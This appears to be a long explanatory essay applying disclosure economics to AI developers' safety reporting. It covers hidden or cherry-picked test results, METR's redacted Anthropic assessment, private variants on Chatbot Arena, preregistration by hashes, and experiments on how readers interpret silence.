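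Publishing later can make the regulator think better of a developer, even though prompt disclosure would seem to show that it has nothing to hide. The 2011 draft of *Not Only What But also When* explains why. Suppose the developer published its hacking result in April, and the regulator wonders whether it is also hiding a result on evading monitoring. If the developer had held a passable monitoring result in March, before the hacking result came in, it would have published it then. It didn't, so the regulator can rule out a group of developers that might otherwise be hiding something. Everyone in that group has a hidden result below the regulator's average estimate, so removing them raises the average. The proof uses a generalized minimum principle, under which the fewer senders that could be hiding something, the higher the estimate for a silent sender.

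The finding compares only two senders that disclose the same single result at different times, and it assumes that results arrive at times unrelated to quality. A bad safety result may well take longer to arrive, because staff repeat the test or try to fix the AI model first. In that case a late report is a bad sign for reasons the theoretical model doesn't include. A delay can also benefit the developer even if the eventual report is complete. If customers choose an AI model in the first few weeks, the developer with a score of 0.25 benefits from a higher estimate while they are choosing.

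Sometimes an expected report never appears. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of human control, and give it a risk tier for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had published no tiers for the models it released in June, July and September. They were covering an analysis by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that an older framework, under which it does publish results, remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

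A promise to assess every model should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the company has nothing to report, and three releases without a tier should make the reader more suspicious than one. But OpenAI also said the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. If the company understood it that way from the start, it may never have assigned any tiers. Their absence would then be weak evidence of how the models performed, though the reader would still have no assessment of the risk.

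### Reducing the doubt

An overseer that wants less concealment can try to lower p, but it needs to know p first. Dye assumed that readers have a value of p in mind but didn't say where they get it. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that p can be inferred from how readers respond to silence. In the uniform case, p = (T/(1 − T))², so a regulator that rates silent developers at 0.4 is acting as if 44 percent of all developers had no result. If it also believes that 99 percent of developers run the test, its rating is far too generous.

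Proof that a test took place would lower p most directly, even without the result. An inspector could watch the test, or the developer could register it with a third party beforehand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external safety testing, including one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A reader who knows that outsiders ran such tests can ask for any result missing from the report, and the developer can't plausibly claim that none exists.

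If measures like these reduced p from 0.25 to 0.01, the share of informed developers that hide their results would fall from a third to about an eleventh. Further progress is slow because the threshold depends on the square root of p. Halving the share that hides means cutting p to roughly a quarter, and bringing the threshold down to 0.01 requires a p of about 1 in 10,000. Proof that covers most developers would still leave the few it misses considerable room to hide their results.

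News from outside the company can also help. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) finds that reports that may or may not be true affect a manager's ability to feign ignorance in two ways. Investors learn something about the firm's value from them, and also revise their beliefs about whether the manager has information. A rumour that a developer's staff were alarmed by a test might be wrong about the result but still give outsiders more reason to believe the test took place.

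Developers without results would also like to prove that they have none, because readers underrate them. At p = 0.25, a developer that could prove it had never run the test would raise readers' estimate of it from 0.33 to 0.50. Complete, tamper-proof records of everything its computers ran might provide that proof. If every developer without a result could prove this, silence would again mean a hidden result and unraveling would resume, although developers would then have a new reason not to test.

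## What if disclosure is costly or the audiences disagree?

A developer may stay silent even when everyone knows it has a result. Publishing the result might give away a trade secret or help an attacker, so the developer may prefer to let readers think a little less of its model. Smith traces the standard account of this choice to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), who added a fixed disclosure cost, c, to the setting where unraveling occurs.

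Suppose again that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. If only developers above 80 publish, the silent ones average 40, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent average falls to 25 and the cut-off falls to 35. The cut-off then drops to 27.5 and keeps falling towards 20. It stops there because silent developers would average 10, so a developer that scored 20 would gain 10 points by publishing and lose 10 in costs.

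### The cost equation

A sender with quality x gets x − c if it discloses and the reader's estimate for silent senders, v, if it doesn't. It discloses when x − c is higher than v, so the disclosure threshold is T = v + c. In equilibrium v is also the average quality of the senders below the threshold, which gives:

T − c = E[x | x < T]

If quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2. The equation becomes T − c = T/2, so T = 2c, and the reader's estimate for a silent sender is c. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of senders stay silent, and the reader estimates their quality at 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, because disclosing would leave even a perfect sender with no more than the 0.5 it gets when everyone is silent.

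Smith points out that disclosure costs are a loss to senders as a group. The reader's estimates are correct on average, so their mean across all developers is 0.5 no matter who publishes. With c at 0.1, four-fifths of developers publish, which leaves the average developer 0.08 worse off than if nobody did. A developer that didn't yet know its score would therefore choose to make a binding promise never to publish. The public might lose from such a promise, since a secret that is costly to reveal may be a safety technique that other companies could use.

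### Silence without innocent senders

If cost is the only obstacle to disclosure, every silent sender is below the threshold, but if the reader doubts that the sender has evidence, some silent senders have none to disclose. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are silent. If a disclosure cost of 0.1 explains this, all 20 have models that score below 0.2, with an average of 0.10. If doubt explains it, p, the probability that a developer has no result, must be 0.04. Four of the 20 then have no result, and their models average 0.5, while the other 16 are hiding scores below 0.17. The average for all 20 is 0.17, not much higher than 0.10, but a regulator that banned all 20 models might ban an excellent one.

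The right remedy also depends on the cause of the silence. An inspector's proof that a test took place achieves nothing if everyone already knew about the test, but cutting the cost of disclosure helps. In the uniform case, halving the cost halves the share of developers that stay silent.

Better-informed readers can increase or reduce disclosure, depending on why a manager might stay silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, study investors who dislike risk and have some information of their own. If investors are unsure whether a manager has evidence, better private information helps them detect that the manager does, so the manager discloses more. If they know that the manager has evidence but disclosure is costly, better information leaves them less uncertain after silence, so they mark the shares down less and the manager discloses less. A cautious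 regulator that ran its own tests might similarly get more disclosure from developers in the first case and less in the second.

### What disclosure costs an AI developer

The details of a safety test can reveal how a developer trained its model. Whether good or bad results are costly to disclose depends on how rivals use them. If a good safety score only wins customers from rivals, the developer benefits from publishing it. If the score shows that a cheap safety method works, rivals may copy the method. Smith cites Wagenhofer (1990), in which very good news is more likely to provoke another party into harming the firm, so the firm may disclose only moderate results. Trade secrecy can therefore lead a developer to withhold good results from a regulator as well as bad ones.

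Bad results are costlier to publish than good ones, because a detailed account of a weak safeguard helps attackers get past it. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 0.2 for the worst model to zero for the best. The average is still 0.1, but the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.29, because developers near the threshold face an above-average cost. The risk of helping attackers also gives developers with bad results a respectable reason to stay silent, which outsiders may find hard to dispute.

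Legal risk can discourage or encourage disclosure. A published failure might serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but a court might also punish a company for hiding it. *No news is good news* models managers who face litigation if they withhold bad news. When the market expects managers to disclose bad news, it rewards silence as a sign of good news.

To see how, suppose that a heavy penalty makes every developer with a result below 0.3 publish it, and that publishing still costs 0.1. Developers just above 0.3 don't gain enough to publish, and the same equation now gives a threshold of 0.5. Silent developers therefore have results between 0.3 and 0.5 and average 0.4, up from 0.1 without the penalty. If publishing cost 0.3, they would average 0.6, and the regulator would raise its estimate of a silent developer above the initial 0.5. This all requires a penalty large and likely enough to deter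 hiding.

### Audiences that want opposite things

A published result that attracts investors may also alarm regulators. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) studies firms that don't know what their audience wants. This uncertainty alone doesn't stop unraveling, because the firm with the most to gain from disclosing, on average across the possible audiences, will still disclose first. Firms must also dislike risk. Silence can then be attractive because the response to it depends less on who the audience is.

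Let x now measure how good a model is at breaking into computer networks, again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer gets x if an investor decides the outcome and 1 − x if a regulator does, and considers the two equally likely. Publishing a score of 0.9 yields a payoff of either 0.9 or 0.1, while publishing 0.6 yields either 0.6 or 0.4. Both average 0.5, but the first is much riskier.

Suppose that silence brings 0.46 from either audience, because both expect an average model and deduct 0.04 for not knowing. Suppose also that the developer values a gamble at its average minus its variance, a standard measure of spread. Publishing 0.9 then has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so it is worth 0.34 and that developer stays silent. Publishing 0.6 is worth 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49, so that developer publishes. Developers between 0.3 and 0.7 publish, and the rest stay silent.

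When a developer stays silent, the regulator's average estimate of the model's score stays at 0.5. But the regulator has learned that the score isn't near the middle. The chance that it is above 0.7 has risen from 30 to 50 percent, which matters a lot to a regulator worried about the models that are best at hacking.

Some evidence from other fields fits this pattern. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Bond and Zeng's summary of their work, cites a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites research in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. Neither finding strongly supports the theory, since a famous school may see no need to advertise a rank that applicants already know.

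Bond and Zeng also conclude that firms disclose less when rules require disclosure to be entirely public. A developer that could report its hacking score to the regulator alone would know how its reader would react. Developers with low scores would then want to prove them, and unraveling could begin again from the low end.

### Warnings between rivals

Developers also read each other's results, and a developer may want its own to look worse, because a rival convinced that the next generation of AI is dangerous may slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

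The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. A lab that pauses to work on safety may fall behind its competitors, so each lab will act only when the risk is very high. As a result, even a compelling warning can fail to produce coordinated action.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by selecting evidence that makes a warning look more severe. A rival that suspects this has to reverse the usual sceptical reading and assume the mildest danger consistent with what it sees. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

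A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, suggests why partial checking may not be enough. Suppose a rival puts the chance of imminent danger at 20 percent and would pause if its estimate reached 60 percent. A lab that has found real danger always sends a warning, and a lab that hasn't can send one based on true but one-sided evidence half the time. A warning raises the rival's estimate only to 33 percent. If the rival can expose half of the one-sided warnings, a warning that survives the check raises its estimate to 50 percent, and it still doesn't pause. If it can expose nine in ten, the estimate rises to 83 percent, which is enough for it to pause.

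The details that would let a rival check a warning may also help it build a stronger model. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an intermediary to verify warnings between rival states. Labs and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare narrowly specified parts of them with chip inventories. The secretariat could request further access if something looked wrong. This arrangement would be better suited to checking how much computing a lab was doing than what its safety tests had found.

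More openness can make rivals less cautious. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes another race model, in which two firms can stop before a disaster. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest increase in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early. A larger increase restores it, because the firms can then detect each other's choices fast enough to make stopping self-enforcing.

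### Redactions

A visible redaction, such as a black bar, proves that the evidence exists, so the probability of no evidence is zero for that passage. Smith therefore puts the redacted contracts that companies file with the US securities regulator under the cost model, and Banerjee and colleagues also treat redactions as cases in which a firm evidently has the information. But if a developer could delete a paragraph without a trace, readers would again not know whether there had been anything to report.

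METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains very important redactions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised the team. METR also estimated, very tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

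Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details were confidential and might help competing developers speed up. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know much more about this gap than about a test missing from a system card.

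They can infer that Anthropic had the evidence, and that the redactions didn't hide the central finding, which many readers would consider alarming. They can't tell whether the missing details would make the situation look better or worse. In the cost model, silence is bad news because everyone knows which way the sender wants to move the reader's belief. Here the direction is unclear, since rapid progress may attract investors but worry regulators. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would apply to either kind of evidence, as long as a competitor could use it.

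In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. This is plausible, because details of a method that greatly speeds up research would be especially useful to competitors. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR remained very uncertain after seeing all of it.

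The redactions also make disagreements difficult to resolve. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50 percent once one accounts for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to devote to research. Outsiders can examine his assumptions, but they can't tell whether METR saw evidence that refutes his argument. Brinsa notes that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

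A redaction matters less if someone who has seen the missing material can say it didn't affect the conclusions. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 also had redactions. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation for METR, listed what was missing, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of it had affected METR's conclusions, but METR couldn't offer the same reassurance about Anthropic.

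In one case, outsiders learned what a less detailed public statement had left out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, though a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A sceptical reader who assumed the public wording meant just below 2 would have been about right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

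The British Parliament has since tested how far the commercial reason extends. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic refused to give the unredacted assessment to the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science. In its letter (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), the company accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off it continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day (Byrne, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), accepting that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

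Confidential disclosure should harm Anthropic much less than publication, because the committee isn't a competitor, though a leak could still help competitors. If Anthropic refused this request too, fear of helping competitors would be a less convincing explanation, unless Anthropic had good reason to expect a leak.

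## What can a reader infer when many tests were run and only some are shown?

So far each sender has had only one or two results to show or hide, but developers usually have many more. They may train several variants of a model, or repeat a test with different settings, and then publish the best score. The regulator can check that this score is true, but it doesn't know how many others the developer chose it from.

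### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose a developer tests k variants that are equally safe, each with a true score of 60. Random noise moves each test score up or down, independently for each variant. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 4 points. A single score is right on average, but the best of several is too high:

| Variants tested (k) | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Average published score (truth: 60) |
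|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 66.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 68.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0 |

Repetition has a similar effect on pass-or-fail tests. If a dangerous model passes a test one time in five, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass it can publish.

A regulator that knows k is 10 can subtract 6.2 points from the reported score and be right on average. The corrected score is also more reliable than a single score, because the best of ten scores varies less from batch to batch than one score does.

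Now suppose the regulator doesn't know k. Half of all developers test one variant and half test ten, and the regulator has no other information about quality. Its best correction is to subtract 3.1 points from every published score. This underrates the developers that tested once by 3.1 points on average and overrates the others by the same amount. Doubt about the number of tests has the same effect as doubt about whether a sender has any evidence. A developer that tests only once also has a reason to test more, and if testing is cheap, the others will too.

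Choosing the variant with the best score can also yield a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the noise, the best published score averages 8.7 points above the typical variant's true score, and half of that gain is real improvement while the rest is luck.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The clearest documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that started in 2023. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

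In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. In head-to-head comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the platform's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

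They also simulated how much a company could gain, and reported about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't rest on the same assumptions, because more variants should produce a larger gain. If the scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

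In live tests, which don't depend on an assumed spread, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the platform, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had chosen the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that private testing raised a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

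LMArena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits, and 17 points was enough to pass four competitors. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would typically score about 17 points above their average. Luck alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a gain of 100 points, which would need variants that voters rate differently.

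LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, drops the threshold of ten. Under this policy, Arena marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

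The later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Once a test of a publicly released model begins, however, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

New votes remove the luck from the chosen variant's score, and that luck is the distortion that matters most to someone comparing two models. Readers still can't learn from these votes how many variants the developer tried. New votes also can't undo any advantage a company gains from seeing more of the platform's prompts. Singh and colleagues found that going from one private variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

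### How much hidden testing could a ranking survive?

Leaderboard readers usually can't find out k. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many variants a developer could have hidden before its lead stopped being convincing. The idea comes from Rosenthal's 1979 "file-drawer" number, which is how many unpublished studies that found no effect it would take to cancel out a published finding.

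The calculation assumes that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a given competitor, then gives the chance that the best of k variants would still lead by at least the observed margin. If that chance is at most 5 percent, the lead counts as statistically significant even if the developer tested k variants and reported only the best.

For example, the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, and its top model led by 2.61 standard errors. An equally good model would get such a lead by luck about once in 220 tries. With eleven tries the chance is at most 11/220, or 5 percent, so the lead is still significant at the 5 percent level even if the developer tested eleven variants and reported only the best.

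This simple bound is often too strict. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so near-copies give a developer few extra chances of a lucky score. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen considered, 27 related variants gave as many chances as 5 to 19 independent ones. Using correlations measured in public model families, they found that the top model's lead survived 13 to 17 hidden variants. It would survive 27 only if the hidden variants were more alike than those in the public families.

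Outsiders cannot measure how alike hidden variants are, and even for public models the answer depends on the method. The correlation among five models in one family was 0.90 across all questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the combined score used in ranking. That score gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one accounted for about 91 percent of its random variation. When the researchers treated whole subject areas as the random sample for the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92. They therefore report a curve showing how many hidden variants a lead survives at each level of correlation.

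The researchers applied the method to 394 claims that one model on the leaderboard was better than the next-ranked model from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had hidden anything. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. When the researchers assumed 27 hidden variants, a number taken from Chatbot Arena, the correlation-based test supported none of the other three claims, although the simple bound still supported one. On the second version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing after every correction they showed.

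These results suggest that readers should first check whether a lead is larger than ordinary noise. The number of hidden tests matters only for the few leads that are larger. The results don't show that neighbouring models are equally good, or that any developer on this leaderboard hid variants.

### What a reader should expect from private tests

In these calculations the developer publishes its best score. Economists have also studied senders who choose which tests to run and receivers who anticipate that choice. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more in private. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run.

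Their main example, applied to AI, might involve a regulator that blocks a model if the chance that it is safe is below one third, allows full release above two thirds, and allows limited release in between. A public test leaves the chance at one half, so the developer gets limited release. The developer could then run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if the model is safe. A good result would earn it full release, and it could withhold a bad one and keep its limited release. But a regulator that expects this will take the absence of a second result as a bad sign, and may no longer allow even limited release. The developer would have done better if it could have promised not to run the private test.

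Dai and colleagues find that this problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests. If a developer is known to be able to run at most three, it can run three uninformative tests and publish them all to prove that it is hiding nothing. Doubt about hidden tests can also help the receiver. If the sender could have run any number of tests, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver reads the evidence sceptically and the sender reveals the whole truth in the public test.

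*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) removes the public test, so the receiver sees only what the sender chooses to show. In an adaptation of one of its examples, a regulator approves a model if it is at least 75 percent likely to be safe. Half of all models are safe. A safe model always passes the developer's test, and an unsafe one passes one run in five. If every developer ran the test once, a pass would raise the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 83 percent.

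Suppose instead that half of all developers can run the test once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on, and that each publishes a pass if it gets one. An unsafe model now produces at least one pass a third of the time:

P(safe | published pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The regulator can approve the model without knowing how many times this developer ran the test, as long as it knows how that number varies among developers. The developer does as well as if it had committed in advance to the reporting rule that suited it best, but the regulator does less well. In the original example, the loss from adopting a bad product is three times the gain from adopting a good one, so when the chance that the product is good is exactly 75 percent, the receiver does no better than if it refused everything.

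The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they differ in what the sender can still gain. A developer with full approval gains nothing more from a secret test, while one with limited release might. Dai and colleagues also require the receiver to accept conclusive evidence even when it is unexpected. Arieli and Stewart's main result does not make this assumption, but they show that the result also holds under a stricter rule if the sender has nothing to gain by revealing the full truth.

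### An experiment with hidden draws

Real readers may not make the correction even when they have the information they need. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. A balls made up 45 percent of a red urn and 10 percent of a yellow one. The sender could show one ball, or three in some sessions, to a receiver who estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that estimate was higher. They couldn't lie about the balls, and the receiver always knew how many the sender had drawn.

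If the sender drew only one ball and showed an A, the right estimate was 0.82, and receivers' estimates also averaged 0.82. If the sender drew 50 balls and always showed the best one, an A would be almost uninformative, because more than 99 percent of 50-ball draws from a yellow urn include at least one A. The right estimate would be about 0.50, but receivers averaged 0.64.

Some of this trust was justified, since a minority of senders held back their good balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people. But even after allowing for senders' actual behavior, receivers' estimates were about ten points too high in the sessions where senders showed one ball out of 50. These receivers knew the number of draws, so a developer that states how many variants it tested can't assume that readers will discount its score enough.

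Requiring senders to show a fixed number of balls would have changed little when there were many draws, because senders were already showing nearly as many as they could. Showing more balls helped only when there were few draws. With ten draws, the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible estimate from what senders showed rose from 0.43 with one ball to 0.82 with three. With 50 draws, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.39. A safety report that shows three good results from 50 tests may therefore be little more informative than a report that shows one.

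Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, varied the number of attributes a sender could disclose. When the number rose from one to two, senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a missing attribute, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer can remove much of the doubt by registering its tests before it knows the results. The registration would list the tests, the number of variants and runs, and the rule for choosing what to report, so readers could spot any missing result.

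Publishing the plan might reveal dangerous test questions, or let a developer train its model on an outside evaluator's questions. The plan's author can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the document. Changing even one word produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash. An auditor who later receives the plan can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. A short plan should include a long random string so that outsiders can't guess the text and check their guesses against the hash.

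A hash proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that it was the developer's only plan. A developer could publish ten hashes, carry out all ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. A public register would prevent this if it numbered the entries for each model and required developers to reveal the plan behind each one. A developer could also run the tests first and register them afterwards. Preventing that would require an outside record of when the tests ran.

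Registration also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results under US rules. Only about 41 percent of the trials met the one-year deadline, though the register did let outsiders count those that missed it.

AI evaluation has forms for such reporting, but they are rarely used. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist that includes a question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it. The checklist also covers hashes of unpublished plans and the risk of unreported evaluations. They also built a public tool that gathers about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. The tool has a field for a link to an advance registration, which was empty for every benchmark.

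The tool fills its fields mainly from existing databases, so it may have missed some registrations. Reuel and colleagues designed it to make gaps visible and deliberately gave it no pass mark or penalty. A developer with something to hide can leave the fields blank, and as long as almost every other developer does too, a blank field is weak evidence against any one of them.

Full reporting is possible, at least for a single study. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a preregistered test of AI models as observers, lists eleven exclusions and includes a ledger of its requests. The ledger counts 52,988 requests in the main records, 413 of which failed in transmission, and another 9,467 in the supplements. But a reader still has to trust that the ledger is complete, unless someone else holds a matching record.

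The operator of a testing platform does hold such a record. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. By Dai and colleagues' reasoning, a known limit would let a developer prove it had hidden nothing by publishing all three scores. The limit would have to cover all the variants tested before a release, since a developer could otherwise test three, withdraw them and test three more. The limit also wouldn't cover tests the developer runs on its own computers, where most safety testing happens.

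With independent retesting, a regulator doesn't need to know how many variants the developer tried. If an outsider reruns the same test on the released model, the new score doesn't include the luck that helped that model beat the developer's other variants. But the regulator still won't know how the model did on the tests the developer left out.

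## Do readers draw the right conclusion from silence?

Most of the theory so far assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence, but the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment were too trusting. An earlier and simpler experiment tested how people respond when a sender shows them nothing.

### An experiment with secret numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play a disclosure game for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. The instructions made clear that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen to skip.

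Every sender had a number and could report it for free, which removed the usual innocent explanations for silence. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 when they see a blank screen.

Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time and 3s more than 80 percent, but they reported only 44.5 percent of 2s and 11 percent of 1s. Because some higher numbers stayed hidden, a guess of 1 would have been too harsh. The fair comparison is with the true average of the unreported numbers:

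| Version of the game | Average guess after silence | True average of unreported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback every round, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when a sender skipped reporting. In the fixed-role version, their average guess was 2.24 after a skip and 2.20 after a reported 2, so a sender with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it. The second average was above 2 because a few receivers guessed wrong even when they could see the number. With feedback, the average guess was 1.90 after a skip and 2.16 after a reported 2, so senders with a 2 did better by reporting it.

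Senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues later asked fixed-role senders what receivers had guessed after silence, the senders' answers averaged 2.27, almost exactly right. Receivers understood senders less well. They thought senders had reported about 27 percent of 2s, when senders had actually reported 42 percent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated how often an unreported number was a 2 or a 3. People who switched roles made the same mistake, even though they had hidden low numbers themselves.

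Carelessness and generosity towards the sender explain only part of the error. Jin and colleagues estimated both from people's guesses about reported numbers, and found that they couldn't account for the guesses after silence. Their model fit much better when it allowed some receivers to treat all five numbers as equally likely after silence. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the estimated weight on this naive belief in the fixed-role version could be anywhere from 4 to 59 percent.

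Higher stakes didn't help much either. When receivers played one more round for ten times the money, they lost about the same share of their possible earnings. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10 and 84 new participants, receivers guessed 3.4 on average after silence, but the true average was 2.6.

### A few naive readers can protect many silent senders

Most individual receivers were either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all. A developer with many customers may face a similar mixture, and a small calculation shows how the developer would respond.

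Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, every developer has one, and publishing is free. A share n of readers ignore silence and assume a score of 50. The rest correctly assume the average of the silent developers, which is half the cut-off T. If the developer cares about its average rating, it publishes when its score is higher than the average response to silence:

T = 50n + (1 − n)T/2, so T = 100n / (1 + n)

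If a quarter of readers are naive, developers that score below 20 stay silent. Sceptical readers rate them at 10, which is right on average, and naive readers rate them at 50. If half of readers are naive, the cut-off rises to 33. Sceptical readers are still right on average, but they learn less than they would if everyone were sceptical, because naive readers remove the pressure on weak developers to publish.

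### Why experience wasn't enough

In the version with feedback, receivers learned the secret number and their own earnings after every round. Those who had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time. In the last 15 rounds, their guesses after silence averaged 1.50, close to the true average of 1.46, and senders disclosed more of their 2s. In the fixed-role version without feedback, receivers' guesses after silence still averaged 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

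The receivers who didn't improve had seen more silence. In the fixed-role version, each receiver saw about 15 blank screens over the session. People in the feedback version saw only seven or eight, because they spent half their time as senders. People therefore learned more from a handful of prompt corrections than from twice as many silences without feedback.

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, then had them play five more rounds. These general statistics didn't significantly improve guesses after silence, which if anything rose. In a VoxEU column on the 2015 version of the work, the researchers had described the same kind of information as effective, so the evidence is mixed. Five rounds is a short test, and participants had to work out the average hidden number themselves. Still, an annual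 table showing how many developers omitted each safety test might not change readers' behaviour much.

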